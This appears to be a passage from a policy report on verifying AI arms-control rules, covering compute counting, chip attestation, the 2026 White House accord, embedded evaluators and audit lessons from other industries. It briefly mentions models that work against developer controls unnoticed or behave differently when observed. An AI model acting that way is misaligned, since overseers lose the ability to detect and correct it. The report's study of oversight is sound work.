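### What Rule A needs to standardise

Counting computation sounds simple, but two honest engineers can get different totals for the same training run. The usual estimate for a language model is

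computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. But many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can raise the 6 in the formula to about 8. The chips then perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold, and the model is no better for it.

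Rule A should probably count the operations the chips perform, because an inspector can check that against the number of chips and the power they draw. This would slightly penalise developers who save memory. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat less precise arithmetic, since many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The American export rule multiplies operations by the number of bits, and Rule A could do the same.

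Inspectors have to compare records from different companies, so the format of the logs matters. If a cloud provider records chip-hours per customer per month and a developer records operations per project, nobody can match the two. A common format would give each training run one identifier and record which chips worked on it, when, and how much computation they performed. Each entry could also include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that anyone who changed an old entry would have to change every later one.

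Each chip needs an identity that survives resale and repair. A serial number on the case is easy to copy, so the identity should depend on a secret key inside the chip. Owners would also have to account for chips they scrap, because otherwise a developer could declare 5,000 chips broken and secretly run them in a warehouse.

Test procedures would show whether the counting equipment works. An inspector could run a job of exactly 10¹⁸ operations, which takes about 42 minutes on one chip like those in the earlier examples, and check whether the counter records that number. Governments will also want to test what the finished model can do. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

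Capability tests are much harder to standardise than counting. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one. An inspector who tested only the model could therefore underestimate what an army could do with it.

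Some proposals call for audits without first setting the standards that audits need. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, for example, includes third-party audits and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these duties depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not specify.

### How attestation works

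Attestation would let a chip produce some of this evidence itself. It involves five steps:

1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and certifies a matching public key. The secret key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its system software. This is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software.
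3. A checker sends the chip a random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs a message containing the random number, the fingerprint and its settings. For Rule A, the message would also need a running count of operations and a fingerprint of the training code.
5. The checker confirms the signature with the public key and compares the software fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

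The checker learns that a genuine chip was running approved software and had counted a certain number of operations. The count is reliable only if the software that produced it is, so somebody has to examine that software before it goes on the approved list.

The developer's code and data stay secret because nobody can practically reconstruct them from a fingerprint. But an inspector who later sees the training code under managed access can recalculate its fingerprint and check whether it is the code that ran in March.

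Attestation cannot reveal chips that nobody has declared. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and secretly buys 25,000 more through a shell company. The hidden chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, and every signature from the declared site would still be genuine. Inspectors would need the chip maker's sales records or an informant to find them.

A declared chip can also do undeclared work if its owner can turn attestation off. The owner could train a secret model from Monday to Thursday and answer the checker honestly on Friday. The chip's count of its work therefore has to be cumulative, and the owner must be unable to pause or reset it. A jump in the count between two Fridays would then show that the chip had been used, but not what it had been used for.

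### How mature the technology is

Some of the technology for verifying AI computation is already on sale. Nvidia's AI chips since the H100 can sign statements about their identity and system software, and Nvidia's optional software can also help establish their location. Counting all the computation in a training run in a way the data center's owner can't tamper with is still at the prototype stage, like many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues proposed. No government has accepted such a count as evidence under an arms control agreement.

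The commercial features were also designed for customers such as a bank that rents chips and wants assurance that the cloud provider is not reading its data. The bank can usually assume that the provider will not physically tamper with the server, but an arms inspector cannot assume this about a developer whose government may be helping it cheat.

In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered a key that an Intel processor used for attestation. They could then run AI work on an Nvidia chip without its protections, while the signatures still looked valid. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like this out of scope for their security features, but for Rule A they are among the main threats.

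Tamper-resistant enclosures and surprise visits could make such attacks harder, and a network tap could provide a second count that does not depend on the chip's key. Attestation is therefore useful now as one source of evidence among several, mainly for catching a careless or poorly prepared company. It is not yet strong enough to show that a determined state is complying. A foreign government may also distrust a key that its rival's chip maker installed.

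Rule B could use attestation in a smaller way. The computer in a drone could sign the fingerprint of its software each time it started, so an inspector could tell whether it was running the version with the approval step. A standard log could record the officer's identity, when the target appeared on the screen and when the officer approved it. A gap of half a second between the two times would look suspicious. But a drone in a war zone may be out of contact for days, and a signature cannot show whether the officer thought about the target. Engineers also cannot write a standard that settles whether approving forty targets in the morning counts as authorising each strike, because that depends on what the limit means.

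### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to work on standards. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and one of signatures.

The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work and that the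 company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the text leaves open whether the four layers should become law: "it may make sense to codify these steps".

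*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company that falsely told customers it had all four layers might face a consumer protection case, but only for the false statement. If a company openly abandoned the external audits, neither the government nor the other five signatories could use the accord to make it resume them.

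In the third layer, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer could therefore pass with weak controls that work as designed, and better enforcement would not fix this. Auditors need an outside standard to compare the controls with, and the accord leaves that standard to be set at the companies' future meetings.

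The four layers do not mention military use or limit autonomous weapons, so they do nothing for Rule B. The named threats concern what a model might do or help someone do, whoever the customer is. The accord also does not require companies to declare training runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the largest owners of AI computing, have not signed it, which would matter more if it covered computing.

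The signatories seem to disagree with the White House about what they have achieved. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Amodei is closer to the truth, but six competitors have stated in writing that outsiders should check their work, and a legislator could make those checks a legal requirement.

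### Independent assessors inside the companies

An independent assessor is an outside body that a company lets in to check its claims. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

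Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company would rather show that material to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Managed access at chemical plants is based on much the same idea.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
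|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
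| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Set categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR has the broadest access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level internal access, with exclusions that include customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, but the company can approve exceptions. It keeps the six apart from METR's other staff and encourages its own employees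 to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the pilots fall well short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. An Apollo assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that such interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

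Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but thinks they break Altman's pledge. He accepts that they plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which suggests that the accord's third layer requires little. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

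OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. This is mostly fair, but assessors have made a start. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did this, readers could at least compare how much each company let its assessors see.

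Redaction rules have already affected how much evidence an independent assessment could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, not only the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe where they depended on missing evidence, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

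That may be acceptable for Rule A, where an inspector needs to see the evidence but the public does not. An assessor could examine the training records and certify that a run used between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations without publishing the exact total. METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI will give METR records from that run and let it sample versions of the model saved along the way. Confirming the amount of computation would be much simpler, but nobody has given METR that job. The present assessors look for dangerous behaviour in models, and none has a mandate to search for a training run that the company has hidden.

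None of these arrangements covers Rule B, because the assessors work in the companies' offices and would not see how an army used a model on a classified network.

### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

The accord resembles an earlier attempt at self-regulation. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public distrusted the whole chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first no outsider checked whether they had, and the association did not expel members who fell short.

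King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme cut their emissions faster than other companies. They followed 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

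The industry as a whole became cleaner during those years, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Members had also tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with. One explanation is that companies with poor records benefit most from the reputation that membership gives them, and have little reason to spend money on improving if nobody will expel them for failing to.

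The study suggests that the accord could fail, because it also lacks sanctions and its signatories would also benefit from a shared reputation for care. But the accord includes external assessment, which Responsible Care lacked at the time, and six famous companies can watch one another more easily than 1,500 plant owners can. The study's comparison was also observational. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data did not capture. Non-members may also have copied the members' methods, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

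King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law required both members and non-members to report emissions. AI developers report nothing comparable about their controls, so nobody could do a similar study today, and outsiders might not be able to tell if the accord made no difference.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Hiring outside auditors does not guarantee honest reports either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

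Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator in 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the regulator's partners assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. A separate team then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

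Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings sat just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Firms that worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

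Emissions from factories in the reformed group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to other factories, a moderate improvement, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

Repeat measurements can be effective even when they are rare. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked by a second team, and an auditor falsifies ten readings, there is only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten will be rechecked.

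As in the old Gujarat system, companies choose their own AI assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. An assessor that wants to be invited to the next, deeper round has a reason to soften its criticism. The payment arrangements look better. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing, and Anthropic is discussing a trial in which nonprofit assessors use their own funds. But 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, while defining independence as not depending financially on the company under assessment. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled or public fund, which does not yet exist, and plans to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December.

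No announced arrangement includes a second team that repeats the work. METR's presence at both companies could become a partial substitute, since METR may notice if one company's methods are weaker, but confidentiality will limit how it can use the comparison.

A trial with smokestacks can show only so much about AI. The Gujarat auditors measured physical emissions against a known legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement. Checking compliance with Rule A is fairly similar, provided that tamper-evident logs preserve the computing record. Judging whether a model is safe is much less similar, because two competent, honest assessors may disagree. The trial also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the rechecks. In addition, the Gujarat regulator could close a factory. If a national authority could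 not punish a false declaration, an honest audit might change very little.

The army should not choose who audits its approval logs under Rule B. An inspector general's office could assign the auditors, and a second team could re-examine a random sample of strikes. But both teams would still work for the same government, and a commander could withhold the records from both.

### Who gains from a standard

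Standards can protect careful companies in the game between developers described earlier. A common method of counting operations removes one easy way to cheat, because a developer whose run comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can no longer choose a formula that gives 9 × 10²⁵. Common audit conditions would also stop a company from advertising an inspection that covered almost nothing.

The objection is that large companies will write standards that only they can afford. They have the staff to attend every meeting, and the fixed cost of compliance is a smaller share of their revenue. Nolan reported that smaller developers already have a similar worry about the August framework. They cannot prepare to meet it because it is unpublished. The accord could also lead to standards that favor large companies, since the companies that agreed to meet about standards include some of the largest in the world.

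The strength of the objection depends mostly on the threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A $3 million audit would add about 2%, so any company that can afford the run can afford the audit. At a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the run would cost $1.4 million and the same audit would roughly triple the total, giving university laboratories and start-ups good reason to complain.

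Small cloud providers face a greater burden, because they may need special logging equipment even if they never host a declared run. Rule A could exempt those with too few chips to contribute much, as the chemical weapons treaty exempts small producers, but the exemption would have to count linked providers' chips together. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by renting from twenty exempt companies.

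The choice of attestation standard could also entrench one chip maker. If only Nvidia's keys and software met the standard, data centres seeking to comply would have to buy from Nvidia, and AMD or Huawei would lose customers for reasons unrelated to security. A royalty-free, open specification that any manufacturer could use would avoid most of this. It would also let outside researchers and Nvidia's competitors look for flaws.

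Governments could spread the cost of audits by charging for computing. A levy of five cents per chip-hour would raise $3.5 million from one run at the threshold, enough for the audit in the example, and developers would pay more for larger runs. The national authority could put the money in a central fund and assign auditors at random, as the regulator's partners did in Gujarat. Random assignment will make little difference at first, because few organisations can do this work and the best known of them already work for the companies they would have to inspect.

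## Whether a rival state can trust evidence from companies

Gujarat's audit reform worked because the regulator wanted to know the true emissions. Under an arms control agreement, the government that assigns the auditors may itself be cheating. A rival state therefore has to guard against both company deception, in which a company lies to its own government, and state deception, in which a company helps its government mislead a treaty partner.

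Fines, contracts and domestic audits can deter companies from deception if they expect to lose more than they gain. But a government that had ordered a secret training run would not fine the developer for obeying. If the developer refused, it would lose money, perhaps $2 billion in government contracts. Better audits would not help either, because the government already knows about the run and can classify the auditor's report before any foreigner reads it.

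Governments have used companies to evade arms control before. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have submarines. In 1922 German shipbuilders, with secret support from the navy, set up a design office in The Hague that sold submarine designs to other countries and kept German engineers in practice. Germany launched a new submarine in 1935, within months of openly rejecting the treaty's limits.

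LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules probably have to come first, but if Beijing suspected that Washington had ordered a secret training run, those rules would give it no reason to believe an American declaration.

### The distrust argument

The case against relying on company evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

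1. A government can direct its companies, and silence them, through law, contracts and secrecy orders.
2. That government may want to cheat on an agreement.
3. A company under such orders will usually produce the evidence its government wants.
4. Therefore company evidence may be false when a rival most needs it to be true.

American law partly supports the first premise. The FBI can demand certain customer records from a communications company and forbid it to mention the demand. In 2008 the US government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day for resisting a secret order to hand over users' data. Yahoo complied, and the public learned of the threat six years later. Anthropic defied the Department of War openly, but the dispute was over contract terms it was free to discuss. A developer with a classified order to train a model could not publish the order.

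Chinese law is broader. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Lawyers for Huawei have argued that Chinese law does not let the state force the company to put backdoors in its equipment. They may be right about what the law says, but a company that wanted to refuse would need a court willing to rule against the Communist Party on a security matter.

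Beijing can also apply pressure without a legal order. According to the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026), the government responded to a glut of data centres by tightening approvals and setting minimum levels of use. A developer that needs approval for its next site has good reason to agree to an informal request from officials.

Foreign inspectors have nevertheless obtained Chinese company records. For more than a decade, China kept American regulators from inspecting the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China agreed to let American inspectors choose files and examine them in Hong Kong. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, perhaps partly to keep their files out of reach. An AI agreement could likewise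 give inspectors good access to commercial developers and none to the organisations that worry a rival most.

The second premise does not require an unusually dishonest government, since each side may cheat because it expects the other to. A company may also share its government's aims. Anthropic, for example, has argued publicly that the United States and its allies should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that such a company would hide a run with little persuasion.

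The argument is sound, but it shows only that company evidence may be false. How much the evidence is worth depends on how easily a cheating state could fake it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the United States is cheating. An honest United States would produce matching records 95% of the time, because honest companies make mistakes. If a cheating United States could produce them 90% of the time, matching records would lower the officials' estimate only from 20% to 19%. If it could do so only 30% of the time, because some records came from companies it did not control, the estimate would fall to 7%.

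### Access that exposes weaknesses

A state could answer these doubts by letting its rival inspect directly. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and another may respond with war or its own arms build-up. An agreement must give the monitoring state enough access that it would probably notice cheating, but not so much that it learns of weaknesses that would make it prefer attacking or racing ahead to keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement is possible.

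Leaving out the discount that states apply to the future, monitoring deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × A − k

where λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt, S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, A is the advantage it would gain from success and k is the cost of trying. The λ on the left is there because, in the model, a success becomes obvious and ends the agreement.

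With invented figures of λ = 10%, S = 10, A = 50 and k = 1, monitors need to detect a third of attempts. If success were worth 100, they would need to detect 89%. A state that could safely allow only enough access for 60% detection could sign an agreement in the first case but not the second.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. That rule would discourage stonewalling, but a refusal should not count as proof, since a state may have reasons to refuse other than hiding a violation, as Iraq's case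 suggests.

Private ownership can make inspection safer. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer security risks when the sites belong to civilian firms with no military role and the country's press already reports on its affairs. By that reasoning, American AI companies would be safer to inspect than Chinese ones, although many American companies now also work on classified military networks. A cloud provider could move its military customers to separate buildings, which would make the commercial buildings safer to inspect but the military ones even harder to open to inspectors.

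### Daley's three warnings

Daley applies this problem to AI. He first warns that the same information can both show compliance and reveal valuable secrets. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the owner uses them. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.

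He also warns that better monitoring can help a rival spy. A series of harmless-looking totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of broken chips may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these figures with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it has better AI to analyse them, so the inspected state has to consider what its data might reveal years later.

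Daley's third warning is that governments decide politically how much doubt to accept, as they did over test-ban inspections. Critics of a test ban pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, and each side of the debate chose the assumptions that suited it.

These problems make one another worse. Suppose American senators ask for hourly power readings from Chinese data centres. Beijing fears that the readings would reveal military work, so it offers monthly totals. A short secret run could go unnoticed in a monthly total, so opponents of the agreement call it unverifiable and demand permanent inspectors inside the buildings, which Beijing fears even more. Better analysis might reveal more from the monthly totals, but Beijing would know this and might offer less.

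Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what information leaves the site. For example, a sealed device could read the hourly figures and release only a signed yes or no about whether undeclared work had exceeded 10²⁵ operations. On 100,000 chips, a secret run would pass that level on its third day and finish 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A weekly answer would give warning during the run, while a quarterly one would reveal less about the site's routine but might arrive two months after the run ended. Daley notes that detecting a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He also admits that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state.

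### Evidence that is harder to fake

Inspectors who count chips themselves do not have to trust the company's count. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts alongside a joint technical body, so neither country would have to accept the other's conclusions. This is sensible, although a second team of foreign inspectors would add another opportunity for espionage.

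Monitoring hardware can reduce the need for inspectors, but each side has to trust the hardware. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to over 100 countries, and read many of its customers' messages. Trust can be a problem even without deception. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in an audit pilot with a Google model, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and the auditors could not inspect all the code. That may be good enough for a domestic audit, but a Chinese inspector would have to rely on an American company's word about its own systems.

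The two governments could instead publish a design for a monitoring device, build 1,000 of them and let the inspecting side take apart 60 chosen at random. If the other side had rigged 50 of the devices, the sample would include at least one rigged device about 96% of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise that it was rigged, and Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip against its published design is an unsolved problem. Re-running declared work would need a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

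A simple power meter is easier for both sides to check and does not depend on a key inside the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter could usually detect training hidden among the finished models a datacentre had declared it was running. The best method of hiding the training was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. On 100,000 chips, that would stretch a 29-day run to 56 days and give the meter more time to detect it.

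Records from buyers and sellers can also show that a country is lying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing what a country declares with customs data, large payments and electricity use. Economists have used the same idea to question Chinese growth figures that did not fit the country's energy consumption. A country that cheats could respond by paying through shell companies, using old chips or making its own.

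Several matching records are weak evidence if one government can alter them all. If the United States wanted to hide a purchase of Nvidia chips, it might also need silence from TSMC in Taiwan and from the South Korean companies that make most of the memory. China could hide a purchase more easily if it used Huawei chips made in China and power from its state-owned grid. As China replaces foreign chips with its own, American officials will lose some of the evidence that would be hardest for Beijing to fake.

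Spies and whistleblowers do not depend on the suspected government's cooperation, and the nuclear record suggests they are essential. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that inspections designed for declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The think tank IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign AI computing.

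But discovery can depend heavily on luck. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, according to Coe and Vaynman. An agency may also be unable to publish what it knows without exposing its source, so a true accusation can look like propaganda.

### When the records do not match

Suppose an American cloud provider declares 100,000 chips at one site. The joint secretariat compares the provider's declaration with two other records for the same quarter.

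| Record | Figure | Chips it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs and other work | 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 |
| Average power at the site's meter | 184 megawatts | 115,000 |
| Chip maker's sales to the provider | 120,000 chips | 120,000 |

According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, each chip and the equipment around it draws about 1 kilowatt, and cooling typically adds 60%, so 100,000 chips should need 160 megawatts. The extra 24 megawatts could power 15,000 more chips, which would reach Rule A's threshold in a little over six months.

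Cooling may be an innocent explanation for the gap. Parshall puts the extra power it needs at 30% to 110%, and 84% would account for all of it. The secretariat therefore asks for separate readings for the computers and the cooling. If the computers draw 115 megawatts, the site is probably running undeclared chips. If they draw 100, inefficient cooling explains the gap, but the secretariat still has to find 20,000 chips, which may be somewhere else.

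The provider says 5,000 chips broke and 15,000 are in a warehouse. Inspectors compare the chips' identities with the sales records and find all the broken ones but only 12,000 in the warehouse. The missing 3,000 would take more than two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The secretariat should keep looking for them, in case they are part of a larger hidden cluster, but it would be hard to justify abandoning the agreement over them alone.

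This works well against a provider acting alone. If the US government were helping the provider, it could order the chip maker to report 100,000 sales and the electricity company to report 160 megawatts. All three records would then match, and the secretariat would need a meter of its own or production figures from TSMC.

Electricity companies can detect a doctored meter because the power entering a line has to equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%. He estimates that a typical grower used about as much power as 16 AI chips. BC Hydro wanted to catch the thieves, but a government hiding its own data centre would control access to the same readings, so this method is much better suited to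 detecting deception by a company than by a state.

### A secret programme without a company

The hardest case is a military programme that barely involves a company. Suppose an army puts 20,000 chips it owns on a base with its own generators and copies a model that a domestic developer has already trained and declared.

The army could use the chips to train a new model. The training would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, which would break Rule A. The chips would also need about 32 megawatts, enough that their cooling equipment would be visible by satellite. The army could instead hide the chips at an industrial site. Parshall estimates that about fifty sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to conceal them.

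Adapting the copied model would be much quicker. If it took 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the threshold, the same chips could finish in a day and a half without breaking Rule A. The developer's declaration of the original run would still be true, and a secrecy order could stop the chip maker from disclosing its sales to the army.

States could not rule out such a programme by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, even after further tracing, about a million chips might have no known owner. They conclude that a state might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They assume that each country enforces the rules at home, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

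Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement, makes more optimistic claims. Rodriguez and Cox summarise them: about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that states could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The remaining 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 202,000, enough for a government that held them all to break Rule A in two weeks. That government would still have far less computing than its declared rivals, so Plan A may be right that the secret project would fall behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors and the hardware. If a state left its military chips out of the first declaration, every later estimate of the share of computing declared would be too high.

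Company evidence would be almost useless for Rule B in this case because the army would own the drones, the adapted model and the approval records. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares detecting a system that behaves differently under observation to finding a logic bomb, hidden code that does nothing until triggered. Oxford AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons will face "severe political challenges". A rival would have to rely mainly on captured drones, intercepted messages and soldiers willing to talk.

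### How much cheating matters

No combination of these methods would catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with McKeon, 2026) advises them to avoid worst-case thinking. When governments are uncertain about a powerful technology, they find the worst scenario hard to dismiss, as Americans did with a Soviet first strike, and can make damaging choices as a result. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, offered a more practical standard for the INF Treaty. He thought verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

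The opposing view is that a small violation in AI could be decisive. If a secret project found a way to make AI improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and a response might come too late. Coe and Vaynman's model explains why the two sides disagree about inspections. In the earlier example, doubling the advantage from cheating raised the necessary detection rate from 33% to 89%, so someone who expects AI to give one state lasting dominance should demand far more access than someone who expects rivals to catch up.

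Panda's advice suits Rule A better than a cap on training. Since Rule A allows declared runs of any size, a state that cheats gains only surprise, whereas under a cap it would also gain a model that its rival could not build. Governments could therefore accept weaker verification for Rule A, unless they thought that a few months of secrecy could decide the race. The nuclear record gives some support to starting with an imperfect system. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then made the inspections much stronger. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear systems, all of which replaced weaker ones. However, a government could not count on learning from the first failure if it expected that failure to be irreversible.

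Detection also has to lead to a response. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is often unwilling to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If so, demanding perfect evidence may do more harm than a modest gap in monitoring, because the demand gives a reluctant government another reason to wait.

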